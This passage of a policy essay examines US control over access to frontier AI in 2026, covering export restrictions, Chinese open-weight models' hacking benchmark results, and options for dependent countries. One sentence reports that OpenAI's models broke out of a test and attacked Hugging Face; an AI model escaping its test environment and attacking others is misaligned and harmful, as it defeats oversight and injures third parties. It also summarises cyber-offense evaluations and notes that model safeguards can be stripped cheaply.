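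The government has good reasons to keep the tests themselves secret. If developers knew the exact questions, they could train a model to do well or badly on them, and attackers could learn from the methods. But the government could explain what a covered model is, what designation means for a company and who qualifies as a partner. Tillipman proposes that the Commerce Department's centre publish a common method and approve independent testers, while the NSA supplies details of threats in a classified annex. That would help outsiders judge how the government classifies models. Choosing partners fairly would also require published criteria for applicants.

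Keeping partners secret offers less protection if rivals can steal the models. Butcher reports that Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at the British institute, told the Guardian that AI companies' security would not stop an adversarial country from stealing them. Careful vetting can keep a hostile state from opening an account, but it can't stop that state from copying a model's weights from the developer's computers.

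Courts may offer little help to those left out. A developer could challenge a formal export restriction or the visible terms of a government contract, but Tillipman doubts that an ordinary contract dispute would reach the classified test behind a decision. A customer missing from a partner list has an even harder case, because the order gives it no rights and the company can say it made the choice itself. An allied government is in much the same position. No judge has decided how far these powers extend, because Legion LegalTech dropped its lawsuit over the June cut-off.

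### Proposals for a law

Conner wants the government to keep its power to stop a dangerous model. Conner suggests that Congress may need to give the president a clear, temporary power to restrict one, with compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the decision. The same safeguards would apply whichever law the president used. Conner describes two bills introduced in 2026, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to deal with some of these problems.

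Other legislators have concentrated on testing. The Congressional Research Service mentions the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, which would require evaluations of certain models before use. It also cites a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which covers transparency and security tests for frontier models. Supporters of any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will have to reintroduce it.

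Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a stricter law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place independent evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. Axios reported in December that Sacks had called the plan "regulatory capture".

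Amodei's plan would give much of the government's informal influence over developers a legal basis and, unlike the executive order, would cover training as well as release. But a power to block unsafe training would not determine who should receive a model that the government considers safe enough for some users but not for everyone. A law to settle that would need published criteria for trusted partners, a deadline for decisions and a way to appeal. It would also have to specify whether a foreign government could apply, which the executive order leaves open.

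## Do China's open models undo American control over access?

The White House's AI framework does not restrict open-weight models, so a foreign ministry or company that can't become a trusted partner can still download a Chinese one. A good free model reduces American leverage, because a country that controls access to its model can demand only what the model's advantage over the best alternative is worth, plus the cost of switching. The remaining leverage depends on how good the Chinese models are and whether the people who download them can run them.

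### What it takes to run a downloaded model

Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights take up 2,800 gigabytes at one byte each. Nvidia's H200 chip holds 141 gigabytes, so a user needs 20 of them to load one copy, plus more memory to handle requests. Storing each weight in half a byte cuts the number to ten, usually with a small loss of quality. One copy can serve many people at once, but a national health service would need many copies. Smaller models are much easier to run. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 has 320 billion weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, and would fit on three H200s at one byte per weight.

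Most of the suitable chips are American, so a country that needs an export licence to buy them still depends on Washington, though less than a customer of a hosted service does.

The user also takes over work that Anthropic or OpenAI would otherwise do, such as keeping the service running, protecting the servers, filtering harmful requests and testing each new version before installing it. In the Washington Examiner article *America’s AI edge is trust. China is betting we’ll squander it* (2026), Jake Sotiriadis, a retired US Air Force intelligence officer, argues that sovereignty requires control over data, updates, security and legal jurisdiction, not just a downloaded model.

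In return, the user sends no data back to the developer, which cannot change or retire the model, as AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out. (AISI is Britain's AI Security Institute.)

A user without enough chips to run an open model can rent a copy that someone else hosts. If a French bank rents one from an American company, Washington could in principle order that company to cut the bank off. But the bank could then load the same weights onto a French company's machines and keep most of the software it had built around them. It could not do this with a closed model, because the developer decides who may host it.

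### The July 2026 test of Kimi K3

A week after Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published a two-part joint test of the model's hacking ability, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

The first, Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench, tests models on 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. It measures how far a model gets in turning each flaw into an attack. An early stage is crashing the program, and the last is running any code the attacker chooses, which can give the attacker control of the target. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, against 24 per cent for the best earlier open-weight model, GLM-5.2. The top American models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack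 ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). Kimi K3 never reached the last stage, while the best closed models reached it on an average of 20 flaws.

In the second part, the simulated corporate network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average. The network has about 20 computers, and a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to break into all of it. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven.

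ExploitBench gives firmer evidence of a gap than a test with only ten attempts, where chance has a large effect on the results. But even a one-in-ten success rate is useful to an attacker. If the attempts are independent, someone who attacks ten equally weak networks has a 65 per cent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of breaking into at least one.

Real companies would be harder to attack than this network, which had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a planted way in. The testers also ran the American models with their outer safeguards off, so ordinary customers would have got less help from them. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited the testers to a few evaluations, so their overall cyber score for Kimi K3 is based only on ExploitBench.

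### How large is the gap now?

Those results were out of date by December. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported on 8 December that Moonshot's next model had caught up with Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger security. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November. Five months after Washington barred foreigners from using Mythos 5, anyone with enough chips could run a model about as good at breaking into these networks.

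Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack on a small network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, too small a difference to mean anything. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once, while Mythos 5 came close but failed. Each successful attack by Kimi cost about $42, and the model refused none of the tasks. Neither model broke into the institute's hardest network, though OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had both done so. The new networks also lacked active defenders.

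Researchers usually measure the gap in time, by finding how much earlier a closed model first matched an open model's score. Using this method, AISI estimated in July that open models were four to seven months behind in hacking, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. In December it judged that the gap had "broadly held". Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a similar figure for GLM-5.3, using an index from the research group Epoch AI.

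Epoch AI found in May that the best open models had been four months behind in general ability, on average, since January. On 3 December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind. These figures suggest that Chinese developers have more trouble catching up in hacking than in other work, but CAISI found the opposite for GLM-5.2, which matched a six-month-old American model overall and a four-month-old one in hacking. The choice of tests can evidently change the estimated gap by a couple of months.

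Open models can stay the same number of months behind closed models while falling further behind in ability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models are 4.4 months behind in the length of task they can complete, measured by how long the task would take a person. For closed models, that length was doubling every 5.5 months, so they could handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5) = 1.74 times as long as open models could. If it doubled every three months, the same delay would mean closed models could handle tasks almost 2.8 times as long. These comparisons leave out the stronger models that Anthropic and OpenAI keep for their own use.

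Chinese developers may owe part of their speed to American models. In a November 2026 report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China concluded that much of China's apparent progress comes from distillation, which Chinese developers carried out through fraudulent accounts and proxy networks. If that is right, better vetting by American companies would slow Chinese developers and widen the American lead, though it is unclear by how much. The American developers who complain of distillation have a commercial interest in the answer.

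### Who uses Chinese models?

The same House report has some of the best evidence on adoption, because the committees obtained documents and briefings from three American companies, Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere (the maker of the programming tool Cursor). IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) summarises what Airbnb and DoorDash disclosed. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that cost it at least $5,000 each to run. It estimated that replacing one of them, which was part of a larger system, could take six months.

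Neither company had paid a Chinese developer, so sales figures are a poor measure of how widely companies use these models. The committees acknowledge that much of this use is hard to track. They also chose the three companies as examples, so one cannot tell from the report what share of American business relies on Chinese AI.

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fireworks, an American company that hosts open models, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day in August. That was twice what OpenAI's service for developers had handled at the end of March. The comparison exaggerates the switch to Chinese models, since the two figures are months apart and Fireworks also hosts models from other countries. The paper adds that the Chinese models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming tasks that made Anthropic rich, whereas hardly anyone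 had done valuable work with DeepSeek's famous R1 model of January 2025.

Price is a large part of the appeal of China's open models. AISI calculated that one long attempt at a simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, though V4-Pro did not get as far. Users can also adapt open models to needs that large American developers neglect. CIGI describes, for example, a version of Qwen that researchers in Montreal trained further on 20 African languages.

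Anyone can use open-weight models without asking permission, which helps both defenders and attackers. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face used open-weight models to help fend off the attack, The Decoder reported. A few months later, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool with a DeepSeek model.

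### What does China gain by giving models away?

Beijing encourages open release. According to the House report, China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy have described a strategy of combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". Foreigners would get used to Chinese technology and then find it hard to switch to alternatives.

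This power is weaker than what the United States has over users of a hosted model. Alibaba can't control Airbnb's copy of Qwen, but it can hope that Airbnb's engineers will choose the next Qwen because they know the last one, and perhaps that some users will buy its cloud services. A developer also influences what its model says. Sotiriadis cites a CAISI finding that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese government narratives as American models did. This could matter a great deal in a school but very little in a program that sorts invoices.

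Chinese developers have started to attach conditions to their open models. Moonshot released Kimi K3 under a custom licence, TechInformed reported, and the House report notes that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Z.ai has tried tiering access by time. In August it announced that it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Vetted security partners helped evaluate the model during the delay, and Z.ai then published the weights under a licence with very few restrictions. A two-week delay gives little time to prepare to a hospital that takes months to update its software.

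Beijing may go further and restrict foreign access to China's most advanced models. The House report mentions press accounts that the government has considered doing so. If it did, Chinese developers would lose the goodwill they earned through open release. The restriction would also help Washington, because the best alternative to American models would stop improving and countries would have more to lose from an American cut-off.

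### Minerals as counter-leverage

China has more direct leverage over the United States through the minerals that go into electronics, motors and weapons. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for seven rare-earth elements and for magnets that contain them. That July, Washington linked the resumption of H20 chip sales to the return of these magnets.

In October 2025 China announced much broader rules, modelled on American chip controls. A company outside China would have needed a Chinese licence to export certain products if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of their value. Officials would have decided applications involving the most advanced chips case by case. China suspended the new rules the following month as part of a trade truce.

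Mineral controls are harder to escape than controls on AI models, because magnets can't be downloaded and a new mine and refinery take years to build. But using them also hurts China, because every interruption encourages other countries to finance their own supply, which is one purpose of Pax Silica. The controls also protect only China's interests. A Brazilian company that loses access to an American model gains nothing from China's control of the magnet supply unless Beijing chooses to bargain on its behalf.

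### American responses

US officials have considered several ways to discourage the use of Chinese models. In 2025 the administration considered letting American companies host them only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach, Axios reported. The Commerce Department also weighed adding developers to its Entity List, which restricts dealings with named foreign companies. Z.ai was already on that list and kept publishing its model weights. By September, according to Mozilla, the US government had debated a ban and decided against it.

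The House committees proposed narrower limits in November. Their 12 recommendations include keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and out of sensitive functions in critical infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). The committees also want an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product, because a supplier can rename and adapt a Chinese model without telling its customers.

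The committees compare Chinese models with Huawei's phone equipment, which Congress created a $5 billion programme to remove from American networks. The comparison is good on the cost of replacement, since DoorDash's six months shows that replacing a model can be slow. It is weaker on coercion, because Alibaba cannot force DoorDash to replace a model that DoorDash runs itself, but a sudden American ban could. A ban would also make American companies pay more for their defences, while attackers abroad could still use the same models.

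The other response is to compete. In September, Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026). In November, two senior House Republicans urged Trump to support low-cost American models (The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*). American companies do publish open models, but these are further behind the frontier than Chinese ones. On Raschka's measure, Amazon's Ergo trailed the frontier by 177 days in early December, nearly twice Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag.

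Promoting American open models might win users back from Chinese ones, but it would give up some American leverage and hurt the companies that sell closed models. On 17 August, three days after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned about open-weight models with hacking skills near the state of the art. Supporters of open models worry more about a monopoly than about such risks. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, compares the closed developers to the company that once tried to control how people reached the web. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration, too, "seems more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition.

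Brockman's side is right that publication is irreversible. The House report says that anyone can strip the safeguards from Z.ai's model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. But restraint by American developers would delay the spread of hacking ability only until a Chinese developer published an equally good model, and the best Chinese open models are already better than the best American open models. Restrictions would therefore achieve little without China's cooperation.

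### Does exclusion drive users to China?

Many critics of American policy argue that China's open models undo American control over access. In a CIGI essay, Rafal Rohozinski writes that every tightening of chip controls "strengthens the case for DeepSeek". Sotiriadis points to June 2026, when Z.ai released GLM-5.2 four days after the US government cut foreigners off from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Z.ai's shares rose by as much as 48 per cent, and Chinese state media contrasted American restriction with Chinese openness.

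The rise in Z.ai's share price shows that investors expected the company to do well, perhaps because they were impressed by its new model, GLM-5.2, which CAISI judged to be probably the best open model at the time. The rise does not show that any Anthropic customer moved to Z.ai, and customers had little reason to switch for better quality. GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025, and foreigners who lost Fable 5 still had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, both newer than GPT-5.2.

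The best-documented users of Chinese models, Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, are American companies that could buy any public American model. They chose Chinese ones for price, quality and the freedom to adapt them. The House committees had already seen this trend when they opened their investigation in April, two months before the cut-off, and it was the reason they did so. Exclusion matters more for Chinese-owned companies, which have few other options once Anthropic and OpenAI refuse them. Even so, many of them would probably have used Chinese models anyway.

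So far, the evidence that low prices attract users to Chinese models is much stronger than the evidence that American restrictions push them there. A fair test would compare how foreign and American customers changed their use of Chinese models after 12 June, since price affected both groups but only foreign customers had reason to fear another order. Even that test could miss slower effects, because a government that lost confidence in American suppliers in June is unlikely to have replaced its systems by December but might already have changed what it planned to buy next.

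## What can countries that depend on foreign AI do?

A country that relies on American AI can train its own frontier model, keep a weaker fallback, threaten to withhold something the United States needs, or negotiate guarantees of access. The best choice depends partly on what it fears. Leicht, in an essay on how middle powers should import AI, distinguishes three risks: a developer could raise its prices, a developer short of chips could serve other customers first, or a government could order a complete cut-off. Switching to another American developer helps if one raises its prices, but it does not help if the US government orders a cut-off.

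| Option | Cost | Speed | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build a frontier model | Tens of billions of dollars, and rising | Many years, with no certainty of catching up | Loss of foreign models, but not of foreign chips |
| Keep a fallback | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Months to a few years | Complete loss of service |
| Use counter-leverage | Little to hold, potentially a great deal to use | Quick to threaten, often slow to hurt | Deliberate pressure |
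| Negotiate guarantees | Concessions to Washington or a developer | Months or years | Sudden and careless cut-offs, if the promise holds |

### Building a frontier model

A cluster of 100,000 AI chips, a typical size for frontier work in 2026, costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of power, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. A one-gigawatt data centre costs almost $40 billion, and its chips lose value quickly as better ones appear. Training one frontier model in 2026 costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and projections for late 2027 range from $1 billion to $3 billion.

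A newcomer also has to catch up with competitors that keep spending more. The cost of a frontier model's final training run has multiplied by about 2.4 each year since 2016. At that rate, it would rise almost fourteenfold in three years (2.4³ ≈ 13.8), so a government that took three years to match today's spending would still be far behind.

Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that no state outside the United States and China is credibly on track to develop frontier AI independently. Power connections take years, few people can do the research, and money alone cannot buy the leading laboratories' experience. Even a successful newcomer would probably still need foreign chips. In *The Great AI Game*, a study for an Austrian institute, Späth (2026) likewise argues that almost every state can choose only between forms of "managed dependency".

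The European Union as a whole could afford a $40 billion data centre, which would cost about 0.2 per cent of its annual output of roughly $20 trillion. Belfield describes a possible allied project without the United States that would combine Dutch and East Asian chip-making, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap electricity from Canada, France and Scandinavia. If the allies kept those resources for themselves, they would also slow American developers.

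Such a project could be useful without reaching the frontier. Better methods halve the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so a group of governments could match a two-year-old model with roughly an eighth of the original computation. They would then have a supplier that could keep improving its models even if Washington restricted access to American models and Beijing stopped the publication of open Chinese ones.

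Europe's current plans are much smaller than America's. In November 2026, Ursula von der Leyen said Europe planned seven AI "gigafactories" for about €30 billion, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026). Under an earlier plan, each site would have about 100,000 chips. At that size, all seven would have about 700,000 chips, while Woodward and Rogoyski put SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 alone at 550,000.

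A joint project would also be hard to hold together. Belfield doubts that Japan, South Korea and Taiwan could defy Washington while they depend on it for protection against China. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance based partly on a June 2026 workshop, warns that the United States might see an independent group as a security threat and offer its members separate deals. Each government would be tempted to accept and leave the others to fund the project.

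Leicht fears that national projects will fail slowly. A government that has spent hundreds of millions on a domestic developer may wait another year rather than admit failure, and may push hospitals and businesses to use an inferior model in the meantime. This argues more against protecting such a developer than against having one. Leicht accepts that European allies might keep a company like Mistral as a joint fallback, which seems sensible as long as nobody has to use its models while better ones are available.

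### Keeping a fallback

A fallback is much cheaper because the country only has to run a model that others have trained. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that enough domestic capacity for government and critical infrastructure would cost tens of millions to low hundreds of millions of dollars. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips to run Kimi K3. The cluster figures above imply a price of $30,000 to $50,000 a chip, so one installation would cost about $2–3 million. A budget of $100 million would pay for roughly 30 to 50 installations, before staff and running costs.

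The country needs to have the weights before a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend storing them within the country, because a government can close a download site as easily as a hosted service. They also advise organisations to use at least two independent suppliers and to practise switching to the fallback. A hospital could run its records assistant on the stored model for a day every few months to see what stops working. A US presidential memorandum of June 2026 similarly told the government's security agencies to use models from diverse suppliers and keep operational control of their systems.

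Much defensive work, such as sorting security alerts and deciding which flaws to repair first, does not need the best model. But Woodward and Rogoyski call a fallback "a floor, not parity", because a defender with an old model may face an attacker with a new one.

Britain has mostly chosen this approach. The UK government's *UK Compute Roadmap* commits up to £2 billion to public computing by 2030. In the year after the government published its AI plan in January 2025, public AI capacity grew about tenfold, largely because of Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol. In April 2026 the government launched a £500 million fund for British AI companies. In June it followed with a £1.1 billion hardware plan, which includes £750 million for a national supercomputer due in 2030. A group of British companies is using Isambard-AI to build an open-weight national model, which it planned to release in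 late 2026.

Isambard-AI draws about 5 megawatts. A frontier training cluster draws about 25 to 35 times as much, and a one-gigawatt data centre would draw 200 times as much. The whole £2 billion would probably not pay for one 100,000-chip cluster. *'Resilience or reliance'* (Koopman, 2026) reports that British technology executives asked in September for more than £20 billion for sovereign AI infrastructure. That would buy about two-thirds of a one-gigawatt data centre.

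Woodward and Rogoyski judge that the remaining risk for a country as well equipped as Britain is "chiefly diplomatic rather than technical". That is true of access to the newest models, but moving public services to a fallback would still be a large technical job. If a ministry keeps its records, software and AI model on one American company's cloud, a supercomputer in Bristol cannot quickly replace that cloud. UKTN's *The UK's AI future depends on more than compute* (2026) puts the British government's contracts with large American technology companies at an estimated £8 billion.

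### What could allies withhold?

The Netherlands has the most obvious means of retaliation because a Dutch company, ASML, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. If the Dutch government stopped exports, chipmakers could not expand as planned, but their existing machines would keep working while parts and servicing lasted. ASML would lose sales immediately, while American AI companies might notice little for months. Many of ASML's most important customers are in Taiwan and South Korea, so the ban would hurt other allies first. ASML also relies on American components, which Washington could withhold in return. So the threat is believable only in a long and very serious dispute.

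Taiwan could do more damage more quickly, because a Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. But Taiwan seems unlikely to use this power against the United States, which it relies on for protection from China. Its chip industry is more useful as a reason for the United States to treat it well.

A large market is easier to use as leverage. The European Union could threaten to exclude American developers from public contracts or restrict their sales, which would give those companies a reason to lobby Washington on Europe's behalf. A small country could not make this threat alone. Woodward and Rogoyski note that developers earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, although the June order showed that a government can override a company's commercial interests. European businesses would also suffer if they lost good models, so the threat is most credible for products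 with close substitutes.

Countries with cheap electricity can refuse permission for new data centres and lose little at first, but developers may then build elsewhere. The host has more power once a data centre is running, because the owner cannot easily move it, though shutting it down would discourage later investors. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, sees Australia's minerals and renewable energy potential as ways to secure a place in the AI supply chain, preferably together with like-minded countries.

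Britain has more to gain from trading its expertise in testing models than from threatening to withhold it. If its AI Security Institute refused to test American models, the institute would learn less about them, and American testers could do much of the work instead. In October, the United States reportedly decided to let the institute resume early testing of new models, which might mean that Washington valued its help. But two days earlier, according to The Straits Times, Trump's AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents, so the decision may have been part of a wider shift on safety.

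The memo from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance points out that a country may be able to use its leverage only once, because the other side will then look for new suppliers. Leverage also does little to prevent a careless order like the one in June 2026, though it might help an ally get an exemption afterwards.

### Guarantees of access

Woodward and Rogoyski want dependent states to negotiate published criteria for restricting access, advance consultation, exemptions for allies and remedies, as countries do for supplies of energy and defence equipment. If the Netherlands had made such an agreement before June 2026, a Dutch water company using Mythos 5 to search its control systems for flaws could have kept the model under an exemption for verified defenders. Ordinary businesses might have had 30 days to switch, unless the danger was urgent. If Washington had ignored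 the agreement, the Dutch government could have gone to arbitration or claimed compensation.

A developer cannot promise all this by itself, because its contracts do not override an export order. But it would have to do some of the practical work, such as keeping a list of verified defenders so that it could cut off other users without disconnecting the defenders. Anthropic could not cut off users selectively in this way in June.

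Leicht proposes "compute for access", which would link guarantees of access to data centres. A government and a developer would agree on the computing capacity, the models for public services and the basic terms for private customers. Leicht considers the Tech Prosperity Deal between Britain and the United States the closest example, but it stalled. A shared data centre gives the developer something to lose if the relationship ends, but it protects the customer from a cut-off only if the customer is allowed to keep running the installed model or to run another one on the same chips.

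A memo from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance discusses a similar bargain, "assured access", in which the United States would promise continued access to frontier AI in return for safety and security commitments. A country could use open models for most work and rely on the American promise only for tasks that need the best models. In return, it might agree to protect model weights against theft or to report attacks that use AI, so both sides would gain something directly connected with the technology.

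The main obstacle is a lack of trust. According to the memo, other countries often do not see the United States as a credible long-term partner, and without trust, a promise matters less than each side's ability to hurt the other. A new president could abandon the arrangement, and even a promise made in good faith might fail in a shortage, as the American promise of reactor fuel did in 1974.

Some guarantees require less trust than others. Congress could put the terms into law, so that a later administration could not reverse them just by sending a letter. Other governments can check a fixed notice period more easily than a promise of fair treatment. A still stronger guarantee would let an ally keep the weights of an older closed model in a secure facility, because the ally would then have a fallback if Washington broke its word. American officials would worry about the weights being stolen,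 but theft would matter less once an open model was equally good.

### A partnership in three tiers

Belfield proposes that allies become part-owners of frontier AI instead of customers. Under this plan, written in 2024 and published in 2025, the US government, its allies and leading companies would build shared computing clusters and train frontier models together. Possible members include Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and some European countries. Belfield bases the plan on the F-35 fighter programme, whose three tiers reflect how much each country contributes, how much technology it receives and when it gets access.

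Such a project could rank countries' access by how much they contribute. Suppose, using invented figures, that Japan contributed $20 billion and Denmark $1 billion. Japan might send engineers to help build the model and use it a month after the United States, while Denmark might wait six months and get only a hosted service.

The partners would begin with a pilot, ordering the next generation of chips in advance, building one cluster and training one model. If that went well, they would build larger clusters and gradually absorb other private and national projects. Eventually, chipmakers might temporarily sell their best chips only to the partnership. The clusters would be in the United States, protected by its security agencies, partly because each additional member increases the risk of espionage. Belfield expects the US government to make the final decisions after informing or consulting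 its partners, who could object or leave.

Allies would gain some security from this. They would know more about new models and their risks, so they might hear of a problem before losing access. The United States would lose money, expertise and supplies if these allies left. A ranking based on known contributions would also be fairer than the current secret criteria for trusted partners, at least to countries able to contribute.

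But Washington could still cut a partner off, because it would control both the clusters and the final decisions. Turkey was removed from the F-35 programme despite having invested in it. Leaving the AI partnership would also become harder over time, because an ally would have helped pay for data centres in another country and would have fewer independent developers to turn to. The United States could therefore demand more from its partners than it can now.

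Belfield separately describes chips that start a training run only after several parties have approved it. If the partnership used them, an ally could block the next model, but to secure its access to the current one it would need a copy of the weights or a cluster on its own territory. Without such protection, the partnership would make access somewhat more dependable for the largest contributors and make everyone else's rank harder to change. Countries outside it might be worse off than before, because the American developers that now compete for their business would become a single supplier.

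### Countries with little to trade

A memo from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance suggests that India could offer data and Brazil energy in return for assured access to AI, but it is unclear what many other countries could offer. Kenya is using its geothermal power to attract a data centre, though foreign companies will supply the platforms and hardware.

Poorer countries also face serious attacks. In 2022, Costa Rica declared a national emergency after criminals attacked its government's computers with ransomware. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that a state with little money would almost certainly gain more protection today from basic security, such as installing updates and managing passwords properly, than from training a model. Such a state can adapt an open model to a national language for less than $10 million and share computers with its neighbours, but it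 then depends on someone continuing to publish good open models.

Charities have started to arrange agreements between American AI companies and poorer countries for particular purposes, according to the Stanford memo. A clinic may benefit greatly from such an agreement but cannot insist that it continue. Safety commitments may also be a poor basis for a bargain with these countries, because many of their governments worry more about lost jobs than about catastrophic risks. The Lowy Institute suggests a global treaty to share some of the wealth from AI. That could help the countries with the least to trade, but the United States and China would have to agree to give up some of their advantage.

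### What governments have done since June 2026

Allied governments have mostly avoided a public confrontation with Washington. The argument over access to American models stayed private as NATO's July summit in Ankara approached, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*. In September, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Such a body might help governments agree on which models are dangerous, but supporting the tests would not necessarily give a country the right to use the models.

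The Paris Call of 9 November addressed access more directly. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) describes a shared interest in AI that is safe and "widely available to all". Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the call, but the United States and China did not, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Anthropic's signature would not protect its foreign customers from another American export order.

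Some countries have also begun to work together in smaller groups. Canada and Germany have formed an AI alliance, and *Canada and Germany show what a middle-power AI bet looks like* (Hogg, 2026) presents it as a test of what such countries can do. On 12 November, Norway and Britain agreed to explore joint testing of AI and secure hosting for public services (Teige, 2026, *Norway and Britain's AI Pact*). *Middle power AI agency* (Brookings, 2026) argues that middle powers can preserve real choice by working together, even though none can match the United States or China alone. However, the agreement between Norway and Britain is only a statement of intent, and neither partnership is close to the scale of a frontier project.

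By early December 2026, the United States had not publicly given any ally a binding guarantee with criteria, notice and remedies. Governments have made more progress on fallbacks, which they can start building without US agreement.
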